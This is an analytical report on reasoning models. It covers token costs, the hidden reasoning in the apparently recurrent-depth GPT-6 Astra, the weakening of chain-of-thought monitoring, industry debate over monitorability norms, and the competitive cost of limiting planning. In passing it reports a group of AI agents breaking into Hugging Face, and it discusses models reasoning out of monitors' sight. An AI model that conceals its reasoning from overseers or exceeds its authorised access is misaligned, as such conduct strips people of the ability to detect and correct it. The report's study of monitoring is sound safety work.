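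Casual use leans away from deliberation. Role-playing games and stories made up more than half of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers sent to open models, and across all models, role-play nearly matched programming in volume. Role-play users paid less per token than the median for all topics. People who want a quick reply from a fictional character have little to gain from a model that deliberates first. Their choices are consistent with what OpenAI said about its free users.

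### Paying for hidden tokens

Buyers who want reasoning have trouble finding out what it costs. In July 2026, list prices for leading models ranged from $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) by PitchBook, which sells investment data. PitchBook warns that buyers can learn almost nothing from these prices about the cost of a finished task.

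Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, tested whether models with lower list prices cost less to use. They ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair of models on each set. The model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). In the revised version of the paper, which adds tasks for agents, this happened in 32% of 336 comparisons.

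One of their examples is a competition problem about a lottery, which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Tokens in the visible answer | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

The answers were about equally long, so nearly all the extra cost came from reasoning the customer could not see. When Chen and colleagues set the price of reasoning tokens to zero, the average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8. A buyer who picks the model with the lower list price may unintentionally pay for far more deliberation than she would have got from the expensive one. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found a similar problem with open models, which used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed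 ones.

A trial run helps only partly. When Chen and colleagues asked the same model the same question repeatedly, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, examined what buyers get when they pay more. He gave each model the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and ran Claude Sonnet 5 on each problem five times at each setting.

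| Model and effort | Correct | Average cost per call | Cost per correct answer | Most expensive call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 | $0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 139 of 150 | $0.080 | $0.087 | $0.59 |
| Claude Fable 5, default | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 | $1.99 |

Fable solved two more problems than Terra for an extra $5.78, or $2.89 for each additional correct answer. An engineer checking a bridge would pay that, but a student doing homework might not. The models differ in more than their reasoning, so the extra cost can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

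The two rows for Sonnet should be about the same, because Anthropic's documentation gives high effort as the default. Yet explicitly requesting high effort cost about 15% more, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Moon detected no difference in accuracy, though he could not rule out a gain of up to 4.7 percentage points. The test covered only 30 problems on one day, so it is weak evidence about Sonnet in general, but it does show how hard it is for a buyer to know what an effort setting means.

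Higher effort can also add cost on tasks that a model already solves at lower effort. Sun and colleagues found that, on software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, raising its effort increased the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the model made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7. Across all their models and benchmarks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks solved at both settings. To avoid this waste, a customer would have to know in advance which tasks were easy.

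The market price also does not show how much buyers value reasoning. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the per-token premium for reasoning models fell from 83 times to 0.51 times within two quarters of competition from DeepSeek-R1, which implies that they had become cheaper per token than other models. A drop this large probably reflects changes in which models were on sale as well as price cuts. But buyers did not lose interest in reasoning in those months, and many would presumably have paid more than the new price.

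Aubakirova and colleagues tried to estimate how sensitive customers are to price by comparing models on OpenRouter. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which they take as a sign that people will pay for quality. However, better models tend to cost more, so comparing different models hides the effect of price. Measuring that effect would require changing the price of a single model and seeing how its customers responded.

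### Preferences about something buyers cannot judge

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it she needed. After a car repair, for example, the owner knows that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is also a credence good. A customer whose agent fixes a fault at high effort can see that the fix worked but not whether low effort would have worked as well, and few people pay to run the job again to find out.

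A seller who knows more than the buyer may be tempted to oversell. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes how an AI provider could do this when a model answers a question several times and returns the most common answer. The provider could generate more attempts than it needs and charge for all of them. A reasoning model's attempts can be long, so even a few extra ones raise the bill substantially. The paper shows, using small open models, that overcharging is possible, but does not claim that any company does it.

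Buyers' choices still provide some evidence of demand. A company can run 200 of its own tasks at low and high effort and compare the results. If it then keeps paying for high effort, it has shown a real preference. Software companies can do this most easily because they already have automatic tests. They can also save money by paying for high effort only after a low-effort answer fails. In Sun and colleagues' tests, this cut the median model's bill by 41.5% on science questions and 15.5% on software tasks. Customers who buy reasoning this way want it only for their hard tasks.

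Choices in chat probably understate the value of deliberation. A casual user notices the delay but may never notice the mistake that reasoning prevented, so she is likely to use too little of it. Businesses that never test their settings probably overstate its value, because a programmer who leaves a high default in place sees good results and may credit them to reasoning that made no difference. Spending on coding agents is the strongest evidence that reasoning models earn money, but it is better evidence for the value of the whole product than for the value of each extra minute of reasoning.

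### Demand for tokens and the supply of chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total demand for tokens was rising about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was rising 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand nearly triples relative to supply every year. Epoch concluded that a shortage was near or had already begun, and noted that Anthropic was cutting customers' quotas at peak hours.

This comparison depends heavily on prompt length. Epoch calculated that if the world's stock of Nvidia's latest chips all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are plausible for coding agents, they could produce only 500 million. Epoch put demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so there would be plenty of capacity for short chats but possibly far too little for agents.

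The estimate of growth relies on rough proxies, mainly the number of tokens Google says it processes and Exponential View's figure for all providers. These totals probably mix prompts with output and small models with large ones, and prices fell during the period. Epoch did not estimate how much of the growth came from reasoning.

On OpenRouter, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to 6,000, while the average output grew from about 150 to 400. Only 250 of the 4,750 tokens added to the average request were output, so by this rough estimate reasoning can directly account for at most about 5% of the increase. Reasoning makes up more of the cost because output tokens are more expensive. At GPT-5.2's list prices of $1.75 per million prompt tokens and $14 per million output tokens, the average request would cost 1.6 cents, about a third of it for output. Discounts for prompt text that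 the model has already processed would raise output's share.

Most of the growth therefore came from people making more requests and giving models more to read, especially code. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Evans also attributes the shortage of early 2026 to software development. Reasoning may have contributed indirectly, if agents were not good enough to work on a whole codebase until reinforcement learning taught them to check their work and recover from errors. In DeepSeek's tests, though, agents kept most of their ability on software tasks with reasoning turned off. Demand for coding agents may therefore depend more on how developers train reasoning models than on how long the models reason on each request.

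## Reasoning that is not written down, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Token counts and bills cover only the deliberation that a model writes down. Every forward pass also does work that never appears in the text, and models can now do much more of this work than they could a few years ago. OpenAI may have increased it deliberately with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, whose design reportedly lets the model compute for longer before it writes each token. A year earlier, some OpenAI researchers had joined rivals in urging developers to protect written reasoning.

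### Three minutes without writing

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, published in June 2026 as *Think Fast*) measures how hard a question a model can answer without first writing any reasoning. It tests 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on questions from 43 benchmarks of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related topics. Prompts and limits on output format made each model answer immediately.

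The researchers estimated a question's difficulty in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. They had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and for the rest asked Claude Opus 4.7 for an estimate after showing it examples of real human times. The second was the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed. They ran o3-mini eight times on each question, used its shortest successful attempt, and dropped any question it never solved.

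For each model they fitted a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time t, which amounts to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here h is the model's time horizon, and k controls how quickly the success rate falls as questions get longer. If h is 3 minutes and k is 1, the model succeeds on half of the 3-minute questions and about 9% of the 30-minute ones.

GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. The horizon in human time had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the central trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

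An earlier METR study, which Ward and colleagues use for comparison, found a doubling time of 182 days for agents that could write out their reasoning while working on software. The two trends diverged after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning, which supports the premise that extended reasoning makes models more capable. The two studies used different tasks, so some of the gap may have other causes. But when Ward and colleagues looked at each subject separately, even the shortest doubling time was 246 days.

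Three minutes may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or which of several visible options to take, but Ward and colleagues doubt that it is enough for complex, long-term scheming. They consider their figure a lower bound, because reasoning models rarely have to answer so abruptly and might do better with practice. But some of the questions test memory, so a correct answer doesn't always mean the model reasoned.

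### Astra's forty minutes

In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra may already have passed the level this trend predicts for 2030. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, measured how difficult a problem each model could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The models AISI had previously tested reached about 6 minutes at most. Both figures are estimates of problem difficulty, not of how long the models took.

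Going from 6 minutes to 40 is about 2.7 doublings, which would normally take two to three years at the rates Ward and colleagues found. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists the decline in written reasoning among several changes that make oversight more difficult. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

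The size of the jump is uncertain. AISI had first tested Astra, in little time, for the system card, the safety report that OpenAI published at release. It warned that Astra's result might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card at length in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), put that first estimate at about 30 minutes, where he would have expected 5 to 9 from Astra's general ability. Other researchers can't easily check the result, because OpenAI doesn't offer Astra with reasoning switched off.

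The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A better-pretrained network apparently does more of its reasoning in each forward pass, so it can write less. If that is right, some deliberation will move out of the text whenever a developer improves its pretraining, whether or not anyone wants it to. But a correlation across models can't show how much of Astra's jump came from better pretraining, because Astra also has an unusual design.

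### Why the 27-hour horizon is not comparable

Models that work normally have far longer horizons. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. It also found that horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

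| Tester | Model | Tasks | Reasoning in writing? | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Questions from 43 benchmarks | No | About 3 minutes |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Mathematics problems | No | About 40 minutes |
| METR | Leading public models | Long tasks with checkable answers | Yes | Up to 27 hours |

Written reasoning does not make a model 540 times as capable, even though 27 hours is 540 times three minutes. On a long software job, an agent can also build on its own code and the error messages it gets, even if it never writes down any reasoning. A program that takes someone 27 hours also involves hundreds of small decisions, many of which take a few minutes, whereas a hard mathematics problem may depend on one chain of steps that the solver has to keep in mind.

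The human times aren't equivalent either. METR uses the time a skilled person takes, AISI uses the time strong competition students take, and Ward and colleagues use average times, many of which a language model estimated. A problem that takes a strong student 3 minutes could take an average adult half an hour, so the same model could have a horizon of 3 minutes on one scale and 30 on the other. Finally, METR tested newer models than GPT-5.5. To isolate the effect of writing, researchers would have to give one model the same long tasks and the same tools, with and without writing.

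### How recurrent depth works

Recurrent depth passes data through some of a network's layers several times before the model produces a token. Researchers also call such a network a looped transformer. Suppose a network has 60 layers. A looped forward pass could run as follows:

1. Layers 1 to 20 turn the text so far into vectors, lists of numbers that represent each token in its context.
2. Layers 21 to 40 process these vectors.
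3. The output of layer 40 goes back into layer 21, and the same 20 layers run a second time, then a third.
4. Layers 41 to 60 turn the result into a probability for each possible next token.

The pass now has 20 + 3 × 20 + 20 = 100 rounds of computation, each building on the last, although the network stores the weights of only 60 layers. The model writes no text between loops for people to read. The vectors can also carry far more information than text. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys less than 17 bits, while a vector in a large model contains thousands of numbers.

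With looping, each token takes 100 layers' worth of arithmetic instead of 60, so looping saves money only if it lets the model write much less. If this network needed a third as many tokens, its total computation would fall to about 56% of what it was. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the commercial appeal as getting more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

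In theory, a network with a fixed number of loops is just a deeper network. It stays within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, so it will still fail on a long enough serial problem, though it can handle longer ones than it could without the loops. In He and colleagues' experiments with small networks, doubling the number of layers multiplied the number of moves a network could follow by a little under four. Loops may help less than that, because they reuse the same weights, while each of those layers had its own. If a model could add loops as problems got longer, the limit would rise. Under Sanford and colleagues' result, the number of loops would need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

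Writing still adds far more serial computation than a few loops do. A model with 100 rounds per pass that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million rounds in sequence. Doubling its depth gives it only 200 rounds before each token. To perform a million rounds without writing, it would need thousands of loops for one token.

Safety researchers worry about that extreme, which they call neuralese, where reasoning stays in a network's internal numbers and people can't reliably read it. A few loops are a small step towards it, but a developer could in principle go much further without making the network larger, because the same layers can run any number of times.

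### What OpenAI confirmed

The public learned about Astra's design from a leak. On 1 September 2026, two days before the system card came out, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed part of the model's improved performance to recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person who knew about Astra's development. According to the article, the technique meant that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking, though this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and at other companies were more worried about developers who might take the technique further.

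About four hours later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4." Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to the same post. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

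Pachocki's figure rules out full neuralese, but it is only an upper limit, so Astra could be 10% deeper than GPT-4 or nearly twice as deep. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. Because GPT-4 dates from 2023, the comparison also doesn't show how much changed between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding ordinary layers makes a network deeper too, and the figure doesn't separate those from loops. OpenAI has not said how much recurrence improved Astra's results, or how much it saved.

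Its effect on monitoring is also in dispute. OpenAI's tests found less evidence of misbehaviour in Astra's written reasoning than in Sol's, partly because Astra writes less. Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture. Pachocki also wrote that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture, and Wang and colleagues' later findings about pretraining fit that account.

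Mowshowitz was not convinced, because the decline was steeper than past trends would predict and nobody seemed to have forecast it. He argued that something besides general ability had probably changed. Recurrence and changes in training were possible causes. He also hoped that OpenAI was wrong, because a developer can remove a design feature that hides reasoning, but every developer will run into the problem if greater ability alone causes it.

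### What the new design may have gained

Astra writes less than Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that, at maximum effort, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on a set of programming tasks for agents and scored 2 points higher. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra, so the cost of a task stayed about the same. Both models scored 61 on the same version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

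Customers gained more in speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations of office work on a computer, Astra completed 72.6% of tasks at about 40 minutes each, while Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each.

Astra's lead over other companies' models was small. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable led Astra 167 to 164. Raschka (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that Astra was probably the best model he had used, but noted that it was not far ahead of its rivals on the independent coding index.

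Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this came from recurrence. OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and any of these could have shortened the model's reasoning. Recurrence may have added almost nothing to Astra's Epoch score, or it may have added two points or more, which would account for Astra's whole lead over Fable.

The fall in tokens affects how to interpret the wider shift to reasoning models. Developers and customers were paying for better answers, and written reasoning was the cheapest way to get them in 2024. Few customers would miss the text if a model could reach the same answers with less of it, especially since they usually can't see it, but the people who monitor the models would.

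### Alarm, reassurance and a dissenting view

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who worked with Ward and colleagues, wrote that if the report was true, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." He accepted that the amount of hidden reasoning in Astra seemed limited, but he worried mainly that OpenAI or others would scale it up until models reasoned almost entirely without text. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, feared that OpenAI could now greatly increase the recurrence, which would destroy the monitoring of written reasoning.

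They had in mind a recent case from July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt helped investigate and wrote that his team had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. If the agents had reasoned internally, the investigators would have had to rely mostly on the agents' actions and the agents' own accounts of them.

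Some people became less worried after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had called the news very bad if true, but then described the change as a minor increase in "opaque serial depth", the number of steps a model can take in sequence without writing anything. A researcher who posts as xuan had from the start compared the technique to stacking a few more layers, and said that computation equal to around 100 forward passes per token would be a reason to worry. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too concerned about twice GPT-4's depth, but he thought the risk of gradually moving towards a large number of loops was very serious.

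Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the whole debate. He argued that written reasoning was always going to be too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard, and that it was a mistake to make its legibility a principle. He said researchers should look for other ways to understand models, because any strategy that depends on readable reasoning will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. Achiam answered that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was itself a bad strategy.

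They disagree mainly about whether a replacement will arrive in time. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, predicted that within a year researchers would be monitoring models' internal activity at least as well as they now monitor the text. Greenblatt did not expect strong methods so soon, and thought that if internal monitoring did overtake text within a year, it would only be because the text had become nearly useless. Wang and colleagues' results partly support Achiam, since they imply that written reasoning will become less informative even without loops. But speeding up that decline would leave less time to find something better.

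Pachocki took a position between these two. He called monitoring fragile but central to OpenAI's research, and set out his views in *An Alien Mind* (2026). In a commentary of the same name, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises one of its main points as a commitment that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling as needed, though it can't solve the problem alone. In the system card, OpenAI makes a related promise not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't give the limit. Mowshowitz objected that a promise without a number cannot set an example for other companies, because they would need to know what OpenAI was giving up.

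### Rivals and proposals for a shared rule

Many critics were more concerned about OpenAI's competitors than about Astra. Several experts told Kahn that the release would make the technique seem normal and that others would copy and extend it. Researchers had been publishing work on looped transformers for years, so rivals didn't need OpenAI's help to try them. Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried that rivals would abandon monitoring because they mistakenly believed OpenAI already had.

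No rival company appears to have said publicly whether it uses recurrent depth, or to have promised not to. Nanda was speaking for himself. The large companies did move closer together on the broader question of pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development on 12 September. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) says the body would test advanced models before release, and traces the talks to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

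These plans concern testing and pace in general. Proposals aimed at hidden reasoning came mostly from individuals, and some would restrict the design of models. Korbak wanted the leading labs to commit jointly never to train a large recurrent model that people can't monitor, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wanted them to agree to rule out the most dangerous forms of training. An agreement could, for example, cap the number of steps a model may take without writing. Such a cap is easy to state, and an auditor with access to the network could verify it, but it wouldn't stop the decline that comes from better pretraining.

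Carroll proposed that developers share limits on how hard their models can be to monitor, whether the cause is loops, pretraining or something invented later. Such limits would require tests that rivals trust, and AISI's difficulty with a single mathematics measurement suggests that these tests aren't ready. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to organise an industry standard and warned that political will would not be enough without careful technical specifications.

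Either rule would need someone to check compliance. Dean Ball called the reaction to Astra a panic over a false claim, but he concluded from it that the law should require independent audits, since outsiders were arguing about a design they couldn't inspect. Pachocki also favours mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. A possible starting point is the EU's code of practice, which, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, has developers report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office.

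Competition is an obstacle to all of this. Pachocki was among the 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement arguing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that any leading company could in theory slow down at any time, but that the companies' own proposals depend on others joining. They also list the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles.

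Commercial pressure could favour monitoring too. Carroll expects the ability to monitor and control models to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, because the same alignment flaw does more damage in a more capable model. Mowshowitz expects this to hold for irresponsible developers as well, since few customers would use a system that had become unreliable and that nobody could monitor. He doubts that this pressure would arrive early enough. Customers notice a lower bill immediately, but may not miss the written reasoning until something goes wrong.

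### Whether OpenAI broke a norm

Adler wrote that if the report was accurate, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. That norm rests largely on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Pachocki. The paper recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor written reasoning, which is much weaker than a ban. Pachocki and his co-authors knew about the danger, since the paper refers to earlier research on reasoning without text.

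OpenAI can fairly claim to have followed that recommendation. By its own account it kept the depth low, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nearly 30 pages on monitorability, including results that reflect badly on the model. OpenAI had also warned in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that changes in training and even continued scaling might weaken this safeguard. But OpenAI profits from the technique and also decided how much of it was safe, and outsiders learned of that decision from a leak.

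The evidence that competition motivated OpenAI is circumstantial. OpenAI was barely ahead of Anthropic overall and behind it in software, and according to Kahn, many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models. OpenAI therefore had good reason to want a technique that promised more performance for less money. Nobody has published a comparison of Astra with and without loops, so it is unknown whether OpenAI needed this particular technique.

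The case for restraint has a similar gap. Keeping the depth low counts as a sacrifice only if OpenAI could have built a deeper model that performed better. Xuan suspected that heavily looped models are hard to train. If that's true, OpenAI may have stopped where the technique stopped working, in which case its choice would be little evidence of how much it values monitoring. Evidence that OpenAI had trained a deeper, stronger version and then declined to release it would be much more convincing.

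OpenAI probably took a gain of unknown size at a level it judged safe, rather than abandoning the norm under pressure. The norm seems to have had some influence, since OpenAI defended itself by arguing that Astra could still be monitored, not that monitoring didn't matter. It could not prevent the first step because it set no limit that the step would have crossed. The same reasoning could justify the next step. If each of four successive models were twice as deep as the last, every increase would look as modest as Astra's, and the fourth model would be 16 times as deep as the original.

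## The penalty for a developer that limits planning

In late 2026, a developer that kept its models' written reasoning very short while its rivals did not would probably fall about three and a half months behind them. If it gave up reasoning training as well, it would fall about seven months behind. With lags of this size, it could lose half to three quarters of its share among customers who can easily switch models. These figures are rough, and the penalty for other ways of limiting planning is much harder to estimate.

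### Four ways to limit planning

A developer could limit planning in at least four ways, and the shift to reasoning models provides more evidence about the penalty for some than for others.

| Limit | Example | What the shift to reasoning models shows about its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on written reasoning | The model must answer after 2,000 reasoning tokens | Measures it fairly directly |
| Ban on recurrent depth | Data passes through each layer only once per token | Offers a loose analogy |
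| Suppression of learned search | Training discourages the network from searching among options internally | Nothing |
| Ban on long plans of action | The model needs a person's approval after each hour of work | Offers an analogy, in what customers pay for agents |

The penalty for capping reasoning length is the easiest to estimate because testers run the same models with reasoning on and off. Epoch AI attributed a roughly tenfold compute-equivalent gain to reasoning. A developer with a cap would lose at most the part of that gain that comes from longer reasoning, or about 3.2x. The penalty would be smaller with a generous cap, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached more than half of its reasoning gain at medium effort.

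GPT-6 Astra is the only commercial example of recurrent depth, and OpenAI has not published results for Astra without it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists Astra four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on its capabilities index. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so four points is about three and a half months of progress. A ban on recurrence would set a developer back that far only if recurrence accounted for the whole improvement, which is unlikely. The setback would grow if rivals added many more loops.

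Nobody has quantified the penalty for suppressing learned search. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a rhyme in advance, but removing every internal search from a commercial model would be much harder than finding one such choice. The penalty might be negligible if models mostly rely on memorised methods, or it might exceed the full tenfold gain if reinforcement learning largely teaches a model how to search. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model suggests that the penalty would be higher for general-purpose models than for narrow ones.

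A ban on long plans would mainly affect agents. Customers spend heavily on coding agents, so they evidently value long stretches of unsupervised work. But no developer sells the same agent with and without such a ban, and switching reasoning off in tests is not equivalent to one, since an agent can still plan from one action to the next.

### How many months a handicap is worth

To turn a compute-equivalent gain into a delay, one needs to know how fast rivals are moving. Researchers measure this in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If rivals' effective compute grows g-fold a year, a developer that gives up a gain of G is now where its rivals were this many months ago:

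months behind = 12 × ln G / ln g

If g and G are both 10, for instance, the developer is exactly a year behind. The table gives the results for several growth rates.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Months behind, 3.2x gain lost | Months behind, 10x gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers' computing capacity | 4x | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Training compute | 5x | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| Computing capacity, with software improving 3x | 12x | 5.6 | 11.1 |
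| Training compute, with software improving 3x | 15x | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| Training compute, with software improving 10x | 50x | 3.5 | 7.1 |

The growth rates for hardware come from Epoch AI. In 2025 it put the growth of the largest training runs at about 4x a year, but its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a rate of 5x for frontier language models since 2020. The 4x in the table is instead the growth Epoch AI expects this year in the total computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic.

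*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of software progress, which put it at roughly 3x to 4x a year. Estimates like these mostly leave out improvements in post-training, which includes reasoning training. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess with those improvements included was about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

The answers differ mainly because the rows measure different things. The first two show how long the developer would need to make up the loss by adding chips without improving its software. Rivals improve both at once, so the last row best estimates how far the developer would fall behind them. If the growth rate were 60x instead of 50x, the lag would still be about seven months.

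Software progress is hard to measure because few developers disclose their training compute and benchmarks quickly become too easy. Published estimates for pretraining run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The formula uses the logarithm of growth, which removes much of this uncertainty from the estimated delay. Epoch's range for software implies total growth of between 10x and 250x a year, so a developer that has lost a tenfold gain is 12 months behind at the lowest rate and 5 months behind at the highest.

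The tenfold gain is uncertain too. The delay would be 14 months at the top of Epoch's range, 100x, and zero at the bottom. The estimate could also be out of date, because software improvements can be worth more in larger training runs. Epoch cites an experiment in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the gain from reasoning also grows with scale, the penalty for giving it up would be larger now than in 2024.

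### Evidence from models that are already behind

The formula treats the loss as a fixed factor, but a developer without reasoning models might also improve more slowly. Epoch's capabilities index can test this. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning have gained only 6.

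At those rates, the gap grows by 8 points a year and would reach about 17 points by November 2026, not counting the initial jump when reasoning models appeared. The leading models take about 15 months to gain that much. But 15 months probably overstates the penalty, because developers had largely stopped investing in models without reasoning, while a capped developer would keep investing in its models and training them to reason. Still, the comparison is a reason to expect an initial lag of a few months to grow over time.

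Companies with far less compute provide another check. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This lag matches the estimate for a tenfold handicap.

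The agreement is partly luck. MiniMax and Zhipu do not always make the best Chinese model, and companies that are behind can use distillation, training a model on the output of a better one. Epoch describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation would also help a developer that limited planning, as long as its rivals kept releasing better models. The developer could even train a capped model on answers that an uncapped model had reached through long reasoning.

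### From months to customers

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 to measure how quickly a model loses customers as better ones appear. A leading model's share of revenue typically halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year, even though its abilities did not change and its price rarely did. Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the share it lost.

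To explain these losses, Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly customers respond to capability. They measured capability in standard deviations across the models on sale, using benchmark results, and found that the best models gained 1.03 standard deviations a year. A developer that starts with a share s and falls d standard deviations behind ends up with:

new share = s × e^(−2.74d) / (1 − s + s × e^(−2.74d))

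The 2.74 is their estimate of customers' sensitivity. The table applies the formula to a simplified version of the market they observed in early 2026. In the simplified version, three leading developers have 27% each, and free, small and other alternatives have the remaining 19%.

| Months behind | Standard deviations behind | Share, starting from 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.30 | 14% |
| 7 | 0.60 | 7% |
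| 10 | 0.86 | 3% |
| 17 | 1.46 | Under 1% |

A developer that lags by three and a half months therefore loses about half its share, and one that lags by seven months loses about three quarters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of customers' response to a change in the market occurs within five and a half weeks, so a developer would have little time to notice the losses and reverse the limit.

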